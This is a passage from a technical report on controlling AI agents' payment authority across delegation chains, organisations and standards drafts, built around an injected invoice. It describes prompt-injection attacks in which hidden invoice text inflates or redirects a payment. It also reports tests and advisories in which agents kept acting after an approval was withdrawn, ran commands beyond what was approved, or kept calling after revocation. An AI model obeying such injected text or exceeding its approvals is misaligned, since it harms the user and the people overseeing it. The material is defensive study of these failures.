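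| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

These benchmarks mainly test one agent's tool calls, so the results reflect AgentCap's checks on individual calls more than its delegation chains. One of those checks is on where an argument came from, and the policy can use it to require that a payee appear in a trusted source, such as the user's own request. If the company's supplier register counts as trusted, AgentCap would allow the payment to Orbis's registered account and refuse the one to the attacker's account, which appears only in the invoice. But the sample banking policy protects only the payee, so an invoice that raised the amount to $4,800 and left the payee as Orbis would pass this check.

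Some of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy had not protected an argument or had not marked a source as untrusted. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

### Should the issuer or the holder narrow a token?

When the authorisation server narrows the token, it can refuse to let a particular agent take part. For example, it can decide that N should not work for Maya. With AIP, the company has to write such a condition into the token before B receives it, which is difficult if nobody knows yet which agents the task will need.

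The drawback is that every hop depends on the server. Chiradeep notes that each delegation adds a round trip, and that if the server fails, all work between agents stops, not just new logins. The delay probably matters less than the outage. Prakash argues that 2.35 milliseconds is negligible next to a model call, and the same reasoning would apply to a quick request to a server on the same network.

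A holder can narrow an AIP token offline, but a verifier may need a connection to check it. If an agent's identity is a web address, the verifier has to fetch the agent's public key from that address unless it already has a copy. Using the key itself as the identifier avoids this, but the verifier then needs some other reason to trust the key.

Revocation is harder without an authorisation server, which can at least refuse B's next token exchange if Maya cancels the task. The server also has to check refresh tokens, because otherwise B could use one to get a new access token without presenting Maya's token again.

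With AIP, B can delegate without asking anyone, so it can keep delegating until the original token expires. Prakash recommends token lifetimes of less than an hour. An agent can publish the address of a list of revoked keys, but the reference software does not enforce checks against that list.

AgentCap handles revocation better because its gateway tracks revoked tokens. Like Fly.io's list of revoked macaroons, this requires current revocation data, so the gateway can't check tokens entirely offline.

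Token size matters less for a payment with three agents. Dalugoda estimates 4 to 8 kilobytes for an HDP token with ten hops, and Prakash's measurements imply about 4 kilobytes for an AIP token of the same length. Web servers often limit request headers to about 8 kilobytes, and HDP's header encoding adds about a third to the data's size, so a long HDP chain might not fit. The sender could transmit a reference to a stored copy instead, but the recipient would then need a connection to fetch it. An authorisation server can keep tokens smaller by leaving out earlier actors, provided it stores the history itself.

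For Maya's company, narrowing at the server is probably better. All three agents already use the same server, and C needs a connection to pay anyone, so offline checking gains the company very little. Letting the holder narrow a token is more useful for short-lived helpers, or for equipment that often loses its connection. The company could also combine the two. The server would issue A a narrow token, B could narrow it further for a helper, and the payment service would check whether the token had been cancelled or already used just before it sent the money.

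## Carrying authority between organisations: the standards work of 2026

Narrowing tokens at the authorisation server suits Maya's company because A, B and C all use the same server, company-auth. Now suppose C belongs to Calder, which makes payments for many other firms and has its own authorisation server, calder-auth. A and B still use company-auth.

The token that B would have sent C no longer works, because it has company-auth's signature, which C has no reason to accept. Even if Calder installed company-auth's public key, "maya" might match nobody in Calder's records, or match an employee of another customer, and "payments:create" might cover different things there. C also can't look up Maya's $5,000 limit, which is in her company's approval rules.

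The company could get a single API key from Calder and let B use it for everyone. C could then identify the paying customer but not the employee who made the request, so it could not apply Maya's limit to the $9,000 request. Maya could instead log in at Calder and approve the connection in her browser. That would give C a user to check, but she would have to do the same for every outside service, and her company's login system would have no record of the connection.

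### A grant from one server to the other

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine two existing standards. One is token exchange, and the other lets a program trade a signed JWT for an access token at a server that trusts the signer. They call this JWT an authorisation grant. For Maya's payment, the steps are:

1. B finds out which server issues tokens for C, from a document that C publishes or from a fixed list.
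2. B presents the token it received from A to company-auth and asks for a grant for use at calder-auth.
3. If its policy allows this, company-auth signs the grant and returns it.
4. B presents the grant to calder-auth.
5. calder-auth checks the signature with company-auth's public key, which it trusts by prior arrangement. It checks that the grant names it as the audience and works out who Maya is in its own records. If it can't identify her, it must refuse.
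6. calder-auth gives B an access token of its own, which B uses to call C.

The grant might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "company-auth",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "calder-auth",
  "iat": 1796473200,
  "exp": 1796473260,
  "payment_limit": "5000 USD"
}
```

The "iat" claim is the time of issue, so this grant lasts one minute, like the one in the draft's example. The token from calder-auth might then be:

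```
{
  "iss": "calder-auth",
  "sub": "customer-118/maya",
  "aud": "payment-agent-C",
  "exp": 1796473500,
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "payment_limit": "5000 USD"
}
```

C only has to trust its own company's server. Either server may add, remove or change claims on the way, for example to translate Maya's name. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also describe a financial institution that sends a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but leaves out their account type, which the gateway doesn't need.

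The limit in Maya's grant works the same way and lets C refuse the $9,000 request. But the draft defines no format for such claims, so the two companies have to agree on what this one means. If Calder read it as a daily limit and Maya's company meant it as a limit per payment, C would refuse some legitimate requests. If C ignored it, the $9,000 request would go through.

The $4,800 request still passes, for the same reason as with token exchange inside one company.

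### Theft and revocation across the boundary

The grant is a bearer token, so a thief who steals it from B can try to exchange it at calder-auth. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest short lifetimes, accepting each grant only once, and making the caller prove its identity. A thief could also steal a token inside Maya's company and use it at company-auth to get a grant for Calder. Schwenkschuster and colleagues therefore also recommend that company-auth check whether the caller may use the token it presents.

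Each grant should name only one server. If it also named a server at a third company, calder-auth could present the grant there and obtain a token that only B should have.

The draft also advises calder-auth not to issue refresh tokens, because B could use one to keep getting access tokens after Maya had logged out or her company had revoked her access. Without a refresh token, B has to go back to company-auth once its grant expires, and company-auth can refuse.

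If Calder wants to authenticate callers without keeping records of every customer's agents, company-auth can make the request to calder-auth on B's behalf. To tie the new token to B, company-auth checks that B holds its private key and identifies the key in the grant, and calder-auth copies that identifier into the token. C can then require the caller to prove, through mutual TLS or DPoP, that it holds the key. Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that most tokens in use are still bearer tokens.

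The same exchange works at the next boundary. If C needed a token from the bank's authorisation server, calder-auth would issue a new grant. The bank would depend on Calder's account of who Maya is, because it would never see the grant her own company issued.

### Starting from Maya's login

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts this method for companies with single sign-on, where employees log in once to reach many applications. When Maya logs in to A, the company's identity provider gives A an identity assertion, a signed statement that she has logged in. If Calder accepts logins from the same provider, Maya doesn't have to log in again. A can return the assertion to the provider, ask for a grant for calder-auth, and trade the grant for an access token as before.

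The company also gains some control. Parecki and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth login between two applications is invisible to the identity provider. Under their proposal, also called Cross App Access, the provider mediates the connection and could deny A any access to Calder. The drawback for Maya's payment is that she sees no approval screen, so the token is poor evidence that she wanted anything in particular.

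This version suits A better than B, because A has Maya's identity assertion and B has only an access token. B can use the general method, which works with either credential.

### Transaction tokens

Calder's payment agent may consist of several programs. One might receive the request, another check it for fraud, and a third contact the bank. If they pass B's access token along, it may end up in a log file or crash report. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker who found it there could start a new transaction for a larger amount.

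*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that carries the identity of the user and the calling program, along with the authorisation details, through all the programs that handle a request within one trust domain. The program that receives B's request would exchange the access token for a transaction token from an issuer inside Calder, which would add a unique transaction identifier and details such as the caller's network address and the amount. The other programs could not use this token as an access token, for another transaction, or with a different amount.

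The protection depends on when the issuer fixes the details. If it fixes them when B's request reaches Calder, the hidden text will already have changed the amount from $420 to $4,800, and the token will protect the wrong amount from there to the bank.

But the draft also covers requests that begin inside a domain. Maya's company could issue a transaction token containing Orbis and $420 when she makes her request, before B opens the invoice. B could not alter those details. The token would limit B much as the macaroon's caveats do, but only inside the company, because Calder is a different domain.

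Kasselman and colleagues list a further draft that turns a transaction token into a grant for another domain. If company-auth copied the payee and amount into the grant, and calder-auth copied them into its own token, C could refuse the $4,800 payment. This use of transaction tokens is less settled. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with workload identity across systems, one presenter said the tokens were mostly useful within a single domain, and a participant replied that there were proposals to change that.

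Transaction tokens need to identify the agent as well as the user. In April, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposed two new fields, "actor" for the agent and "principal" for the person or system that set it to work. Raut's replacement draft in May instead put the agent in the existing "act" field and the user in the existing "sub" field. This is probably simpler and safer, because a token with both a "principal" and a "sub" could name Maya in one and Leo in the other, and two programs might then apply different limits to the same payment.

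### AIMS, an assembly of existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues combine most of these mechanisms in AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System. It is a conceptual model that could span many products. It treats an agent as an ordinary workload and defines no new protocol. Applied to Maya's payment, it looks like this:

| What the companies need | What AIMS uses |
|---|---|
| An identity for B | SPIFFE or a compatible WIMSE identifier, with short-lived credentials |
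| Proof that B is calling | Mutual TLS or signed messages |
| Maya's authority | An OAuth token with Maya as the subject and the agent as the client |
| Her authority at Calder | Identity chaining or the identity-assertion grant |
| Her authority among C's own programs | A transaction token |
| Notice that her access has ended | OpenID Shared Signals, a framework for sending security notices |

If Maya's company revokes her access at 12:40, it can notify Calder, which must then stop accepting tokens that are no longer valid, even if they have not expired. Calder gets these notices only if it subscribes, which the draft makes optional.

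AIMS also forbids giving the language model access to credentials, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. It does not accept a click in A's own window as authorisation, so A has to turn Maya's confirmation into a grant from the authorisation server, which might send a request to her phone. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the protocol they suggest for this, CIBA, fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through a task, as it does with the $4,800 request.

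They call the user's task a "mission", usually written in ordinary language, and treat translating it into permissions as out of scope. C can therefore use AIMS to learn which program is calling, for whom, and what that person may do, but it needs something else to establish that Maya asked for this payment. Her signed capsule could establish that, since her signature remains valid at Calder. But Calder would need her public key from a source it trusts, and the capsule would have to contain Orbis's account number, because Calder can't read her company's supplier register.

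### NIST's project

The project that Booth and colleagues proposed at NIST in February also starts from existing standards and aims to show how organisations can apply them to agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) among the candidates. The project leaves external agents from untrusted sources until later, so its first results may be of limited use to Calder, which has to decide how far to trust its customers' agents.

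Booth and colleagues left the choice of standards open. They asked how AI agents differ from other software agents, how their architectures differ from networks of small services, and which standards need adapting. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth (2026) and three colleagues, as the second post in its series on agent identity. The title shares the term "agent identity management system" with the AIMS draft. Galluzzo, one of the four, scheduled a talk for 10 November on the public's responses and NIST's next steps.

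### Do agents need a new protocol?

At a June meeting, Kasselman argued that AI is software and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols because they wrongly believe everything about it is new (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). He wanted to find the gaps in existing standards and fill only those. IDPro's *Assembly Required* makes the same case but concedes that agents carry different risks, because they choose their tools as they run and a single task often crosses organisations.

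Yaron Sheffer wanted the WIMSE group to adopt AIMS but thought it read like a "shopping list of standards" that left the boundary between WIMSE and OAuth unclear. In July, one participant opposed adoption for now because the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count. This matters because many agents use only those credentials, and AIMS asks their operators to replace them.

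On the other side, Hood (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, argues that HTTP can't distinguish agents' traffic from people's and lacks the identity mechanisms that agents need at scale. The identity claim is hard to accept as it stands, because mutual TLS and signed HTTP messages already identify callers. Yao and Liu (2026), in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, accept that current protocols handle basic tool access and messages between agents, but argue that they lack the foundations for open use across the internet. They propose a layered suite of protocols.

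The two sides met in Vienna on 23 July, when the IETF discussed forming a working group on agent communication. The draft record, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), gives the shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
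| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People were much more willing to write about the protocols than to build them. Proponents mainly wanted a way to track long, interrupted work among many agents. In their example, a traveller cancels the hotel but keeps the flight, and the cancellation has to reach the right agents at several companies. One supporter said that dozens of agent frameworks each had their own way of sending messages, with security gaps from "ambient keys". A sceptic asked why MCP and A2A, which already manage such context, would be rebuilt on something new.

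Authorisation was mostly a side issue. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, expected OAuth to handle it. In reply to the proposal, Kathleen Moriarty said that people had found OAuth a poor fit, and she pointed to alternatives. Stephen Farrell worried that the authorisation information passing between agents would be very complicated, and that there was no proof of concept showing anyone could handle it safely. He suggested waiting for others to build one and then filling the gaps.

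Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, offers an alternative called AAuth, which uses a mission to give context to many interactions that pursue one goal. Ted Hardie answered that a token that means "related to mission X" differs from one that authorises an action, and that designers should keep them separate. Maya's case supports him, because B could attach the mission "pay invoice 881" to the $4,800 request as truthfully as to the $420 one.

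Existing standards cover most of what this payment needs. They can identify B and Maya and carry her limit to Calder. They don't yet have an agreed way to carry her purpose, and the proposed new protocols don't clearly provide one. Deployment may be the harder problem. In its March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained answers that agent systems need from identity infrastructure and what organisations have put in place.

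### Drafts and products

Most of the proposals were still drafts in the latest records from 2026:

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Identity chaining | In the queue for publication as a proposed standard (August) |
| Identity-assertion grant | Working-group draft, revision 04 (May) |
| Transaction tokens | Working group has reached consensus and aims to submit the draft for approval in December (August) |
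| Transaction tokens for agents | Individual draft (May) |
| AIMS | Adopted by the WIMSE group, which continues it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims (September) |

Identity chaining has the clearest evidence of use. According to the IETF's approval record, it has "many implementations", including Keycloak 26.5. A company can therefore obtain software for the exchange, but the record doesn't show how many pairs of companies have set one up.

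One part of what AIMS describes is also available in products. OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake all document workload identity federation, which lets a program access another company's service using the identity its own platform gave it instead of a stored API key. Justin Richer, who co-chairs the WIMSE group, said in July that the three implementations differ and that he thought the group should look into it. Federation would help calder-auth recognise B, but it does not by itself give Calder any information about Maya.

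Demand seems to be ahead of the standards. Paul Carleton, who spoke for MCP at the June meeting, said that every conversation with large companies turned to how agents should authenticate. He asked for concrete examples of delegation. In August he published a draft through Anthropic, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), which lists AIMS among its keywords.

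## Re-checking the user's authority outside the model, 2026

C can learn from a calder-auth token that B is calling for Maya and that she may approve up to $5,000. Each payment order still has to be checked against those facts before the money moves. If C's model did the check, hidden text in its input could change the result.

### Assuming that the attacker controls the model

Several papers from 2026 judge an agent system by what happens after an attacker has taken over a model. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi require that an agent be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even if the attacker chooses every word of its output. The agent must also be unable to use a credential stolen from another program, and its actions must leave a record that investigators can trace.

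The assumption is only slightly pessimistic. Muruaga cites tests with 272,000 injection attacks, in which all 13 leading models obeyed some of them, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sends a company a thousand malicious invoices could expect about five to succeed.

The model therefore can't be trusted to decide whether a payment is authorised. An instruction such as "always ask before paying a new account" is just more text in the model's input, and an injection can override it. If only an enforcement point outside the model holds the bank login, it can refuse a payment whatever the model writes.

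### What remains after every limit applies

The enforcement point needs a rule for combining the limits that the earlier sections introduced. The natural one is an intersection, which permits an action only if every limit permits it:

```
permitted = the user's current rights
          ∩ the calling agent's rights
          ∩ the approved task
          ∩ the limits set at every hop
```

For Maya's payment, the approved task comes from her signed intent capsule. Suppose A limited B to $420 for Orbis, and B, misled by the invoice, passed the work to C without adding any limit:

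| Limit | $420 to Orbis | $4,800 to another account | $9,000 to another account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya may approve up to $5,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C may pay up to $50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approved task: $420 to Orbis | Yes | No | No |
| A's limit for B: $420 to Orbis | Yes | No | No |
| B's limit for C: none added | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Paid | Refused | Refused |

B's failure to add a limit does no harm here, because nothing B does can remove the limits above it.

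Suppose Maya moves to another department at 12:40, halfway through the task, and loses her approval rights. The first row becomes "No" in every column, so the enforcement point refuses even the $420. Her capsule still has a valid signature and her token is valid until 13:00, so checking only those two would let the payment through. The enforcement point has to look up her rights in the company's approval rules each time. Calder can't read those rules, and the sample token from calder-auth would keep showing her old limit for up to five minutes.

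The company might prefer to honour a payment that Maya approved while she still had the right to approve it. That is reasonable for a $420 invoice, but it means checking her rights as they stood when she signed, so someone dismissed for fraud could leave behind signed capsules that would still be honoured.

Designers also disagree about whose rights belong in the intersection. Under Muruaga's version, each agent gets at most what the previous agent had, which guarantees that authority never grows along the chain. C therefore could not pay anyone unless A also held permission to make payments. This conflicts with the practice, common with token exchange, of not giving such permissions to a general assistant. The rule above includes only the rights of the agent making the call, and A can set a limit on payments without being able to make one.

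A correct rule also fails if its limits don't reach the software that applies it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly, then issues a token whose only scope is "send mail". The mail service checks the token correctly but would deliver any message to anyone. They formally require that the credentials and checks together allow only effects that the approved policy allows. A token whose only scope is "payments:create" fails this test unless another check restores the limits on payee and amount.

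### The gap between the check and the payment

Suppose the enforcement point confirms Maya's rights, but the company withdraws them a second later, before the payment goes out. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Agents lengthen the gap between the check and the action because they may plan, call other agents or wait for a person in the meantime. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the first study devoted to this problem in language-model agents combined three defences, including rewritten prompts and a monitor for changes, and reduced such flaws only from 12% to 8% of runs.

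*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws since fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved script even if someone had since rewritten it. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments it had not shown the user. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

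Santos-Grueiro then tested whether models notice the loss of an approval. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another fact it depended on. The table counts how often each model went ahead anyway:

| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
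| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs. The three stronger models almost always stopped when someone told them, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. A notice can't help if the approval disappears after the model's last step.

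The remedy is to check and act in one indivisible operation, which Santos-Grueiro calls commit-time authorisation. If one database holds both the approvals and the payments, a single transaction can check Maya's approval and record the payment, so the approval cannot be withdrawn between the two steps.

Different services usually hold the approval and payment records. In that case, the approval service can issue a reservation, a signed permission for one exact payment that works once and expires within seconds. The payment service marks the reservation as used in the same transaction that records the payment. In tests with separate services, each method faced 15 runs in which the approval disappeared just after a successful check. The reservation system blocked every write in those runs, while an unguarded service and three simpler kinds of check blocked none.

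The gap does not close completely. A ten-second reservation issued at 12:39:55 can still be used to pay Orbis at 12:40:04, even though Maya lost her rights at 12:40. The company can shorten the reservation, but then slow requests fail and have to start again.

Checking each fact separately can also go wrong without any delay. Suppose Maya approves a payment while the supplier register lists Orbis's old account. Orbis changes banks, Maya approves the payment again for the new account, and then she withdraws the second approval. If an enforcement point checks separately that some approval is live and that some approval names the current account, the first approval passes one check and the second passes the other, even though no live approval covers the new account. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy all the conditions, and gives a machine-checked proof that this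 rules out such mixtures, provided that the services issue honest records.

### Revocation down a chain

When Maya loses her rights, work that started under them may be anywhere in the chain. Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can achieve depends on how far an operation has got. For her payment, that means:

| Where the payment is at 12:40 | What can still stop it |
|---|---|
| B is reading the invoice | The enforcement point refuses B's next call |
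| The order is waiting in C's queue | C checks again when it takes the order from the queue |
| C has sent the order to the bank | Only the bank can cancel it |
| Orbis has the money | Nothing, though Orbis may return it |

Queued messages are easy to overlook when revoking an agent's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that has received confirmation of a cancellation, revoked the first token and detected that the local process has ended. But a remote queue has already accepted a message, so a worker elsewhere could still complete the job.

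Shutting down every agent that worked for Maya would also stop the payments C makes for her colleagues. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records who delegated to whom and lets a shared agent continue while at least one other authorisation supports it. The risk is that C could then use someone else's authority to finish Maya's queued payment. Zhu and Wang let C continue the work only if it explicitly switches to another authority that is sufficient by itself.

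Their method for proving that the old authority is dead works like this:

1. The company advances the version number of Maya's authority, and nobody may issue new tokens under the old version.
2. Each service that can cause an effect installs a barrier, which refuses anything further under the old version.
3. Each service signs a report of what it accepted before its barrier went up, and of the messages it sent and received.
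4. A verifier compares the reports. If one service sent a message and no other accounts for it, the work may still be alive.

The verifier reports one of three results: the authority has stopped, it has not stopped, or its status is unknown. If a service doesn't respond, the status remains unknown, however long the verifier waits. The software gave the expected result in all 17 test scenarios, but none involved a real outside service. Few companies could demand such reports from a bank today, but the method improves on a dashboard that shows "revoked" as soon as one server has deleted one token.

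A less resource-intensive approach is to make authority lapse unless it is renewed. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that work only while the agent above keeps proving that it is still running. When that agent stops, everything below it loses its authority within a known delay. The length of the delay matters more than it would with a human user. In an example from *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), an agent has made 47 unauthorised calls since its credential was revoked. The paper compares this to a processor core that keeps using an old copy of data that another core has changed.

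The company may also want to stop an agent before the company is sure enough to revoke anything. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates an agent's maximum authority from the part it can currently use. Under such a scheme, a security alert about B could suspend the payments that depend on B, and the company could lift the suspension if the alert proved false.

### Asking Maya on another device

The enforcement point sometimes refuses a payment that Maya would want, for example when tax brings the invoice to $431. It can then request a new approval from her, but the request and her reply should not pass through an agent whose model may have read hostile text.

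The standard that the AIMS draft suggests for this is CIBA, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, wrote it for cases such as a customer at a petrol pump who approves a payment on a phone. For Maya, the steps would be:

1. The payment service sends company-auth a request that identifies Maya, lists the permissions it needs and includes a short message.
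2. company-auth authenticates the payment service, returns an identifier for the request and contacts Maya's phone.
3. Maya logs in on her phone and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the payment service obtains a token. It can ask for the token repeatedly, wait for a notification that the token is ready, or have company-auth deliver it.

CIBA doesn't use Maya's browser, so she doesn't need to be at her desk. The OpenID Foundation also has a stricter version for financial services.

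The short message is a weak point because whoever starts the request writes it, and the standard doesn't require it to name the payee or the amount. It is meant to let the user match what two screens show, for instance with a code. If B started the request, it could write only "Invoice 881" and leave out the $4,800, as it could over A2A. The payment service should therefore start the request itself and copy the payee and amount from the order it is about to send. CIBA permits extra fields, but the two servers have to agree on them.

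Maya's approval also has to apply only to this payment. An ordinary CIBA token carries a scope, so B could use the token for a different order. A suitable substitute is the approval token in Muruaga's design, which works once and contains a hash of the action, the target and the exact values. If anyone changes $431 to $4,800, the hash no longer matches.

Her tap on the phone changes only the approved task. The other limits still apply, so she can't use it to approve $9,000 or to pay anyone after losing her rights. Anyone who can start requests could wear her down with repeated prompts. As an optional defence, CIBA can require her to give a secret code before the server will contact her phone. Zhou and Zhang suggest sending fewer legitimate prompts by reusing an approval while its conditions hold and by grouping related operations into one request.

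### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi applied their standard to four widely used ways of building or connecting agents. They considered four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injection that gives the agent extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent.

| System | How they examined it | Attacks that the default settings prevent |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
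| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Read the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Read the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP, July 2026 rules | Read the specification | Stolen token, in part |

The methods differ in strength. Only the LangGraph result comes from running the software, and that test used a script in place of the model because it examined what the framework would allow. Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. None of the three frameworks is presented as controlling authorisation, so the finding is more a warning to developers who assume they do than evidence of a flaw in the frameworks. A good specification doesn't guarantee good practice either. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

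They also checked nine existing standards and token formats against eight requirements, including narrowing at each hop, tokens that only the rightful program can use, quick revocation and decisions made outside the model. None met all eight. For example, SPIFFE covers identity but does not narrow authority, while macaroons narrow authority but do not cover identity.

The proposed broker is about 160 lines of Python and sits between the agents and their tools. Each agent has a workload identity. When agent A delegates to agent B, the broker issues a new short-lived token, limited to B's part of the task and bound to B's identity. The broker then checks every tool call against the token and records the chain of delegation in a tamper-evident log. Revoking a token also invalidates every token derived from it.

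The broker blocked all four attacks. Dantuluri and Sundi then attacked the broker itself in eleven ways, all of which failed. They tried to forge tokens, remove or widen restrictions, bind a stolen token to another program, delegate a token they did not hold, and use expired tokens or tokens whose parent they had revoked. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but that last result is weak evidence for the design, since a correctly programmed HMAC check should reject them all.

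To measure the damage that a compromised sub-agent could do, they created 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. With an unrestricted bearer token, the sub-agent could carry out all 8,100. With the broker, it could carry out only the actions in its assigned task, 1.5 on average. They acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on how small they made the tasks and how large they made the environment. But in a real company, too, the sub-agent's reach with the broker would stay the same when the company added more tools.

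Another attack succeeded, as expected, when the attacker presented the victim's workload identity as well as its token. The protection against stolen tokens is therefore only as reliable as the checks made before issuing identities, and SPIRE's checks depend on an uncompromised operating system.

The broker also allows some misuse within a grant. It defines an action by its tool and resource, so paying Orbis $420 and paying Orbis $4,800 would be the same action unless someone added a limit on the amount. Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks a confused deputy, but they mean one that acts outside its task.

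Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and the paper describes that product. The results come from their small, unreleased test broker, not from the product. They have not yet connected the broker to any of the four systems or tested it with a live model. The standard they propose is more valuable than the numbers, because anyone can apply it to another design.

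### Permitted actions that do harm together

An intersection check covers one action at a time, so it can miss harm that takes two actions. Suppose B is also allowed to update the supplier register, and the invoice contains hidden instructions to replace Orbis's bank details with the attacker's and then pay Orbis $420. Maya's capsule refers to the account in the register, so the payment to the attacker matches the capsule exactly.

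Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* addresses this with a list of forbidden combinations. Each agent has a scope made up of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations X. When one agent delegates to another, the scopes combine like this:

```
(R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2)
```

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate. The enforcement point also keeps a history of the session, so if B has changed a supplier's account and "change account, then pay" is on the list of forbidden sequences, it refuses the payment.

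Before any action runs, it must pass six checks:

1. The caller has a verified place in the chain.
2. The action is within the caller's scope, completes no forbidden combination and stays within budgets, such as the number of irreversible actions.
3. It belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. If its impact is high, it has a single-use approval.
5. The log is available to record it.
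6. It fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Every forbidden outcome requires a forbidden pair of actions, and when the agent requests the later action, the earlier one is already in the history, so the request fails the check. The proof assumes that the list covers every outcome the company wants to prevent and that the enforcement point handles requests one at a time.

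To test the design without depending on how gullible a model was, Muruaga put the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run:

| Attack | Success without the checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out, AgentDojo | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation of records, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

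The 60.4% figure matters most for Maya. Those attacks consist of one action of a permitted type with harmful values, and checking values is outside this design's scope. The $4,800 payment is one such action, so it would pass unless its impact was high enough to need approval or the declared purpose named the account. Data theft usually takes two steps, reading and sending, which is why the list of combinations works so well against it.

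An attacker can also spread the steps over time. In another of Muruaga's tests, an attack that read in one session and sent in the next succeeded because each session starts with an empty history. Hidden text could likewise change Orbis's account on Monday and let the next genuine invoice trigger the payment.

### One grant for one request

The rule also doesn't catch repeated payments, since a second $420 payment to Orbis passes every limit that the first one passed. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and asks two others to buy it. Each stays within its limit of one, but together they buy two. Enforcing the limit requires a shared record, and the system must check the record and reserve the item in one step.

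He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, build a system around such a record. Their examples come from the management of servers, but the method would suit a payment:

1. An agent proposes a request. Trusted software fixes every field, checks the policy and signs a grant for that exact request.
2. A gateway checks that the request matches the grant, then marks the grant's allowance as used in a store that all gateways share.
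3. The gateway obtains a credential for the bank, which no agent ever holds.
4. It checks once more that the policy hasn't changed, then sends the request.

The allowance stays used even if the bank's reply gets lost. C then has no record of whether Orbis received the money, and retrying might pay Orbis twice. KedgeFlow records the outcome as unknown until the target confirms what happened.

He and Yu made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 allowances, many of them simultaneous, and exactly 82 succeeded. They also ran twelve tests of the whole gateway, covering cases such as altered requests, forged approvals and lost replies, and all twelve ended as the design predicts. In one test, 32 identical calls reached the gateway together, and only one took effect. Everything ran on one computer with a simulated target and scripted attacks, so the tests support the gateway's logic but don't show how it would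 behave in a real network.

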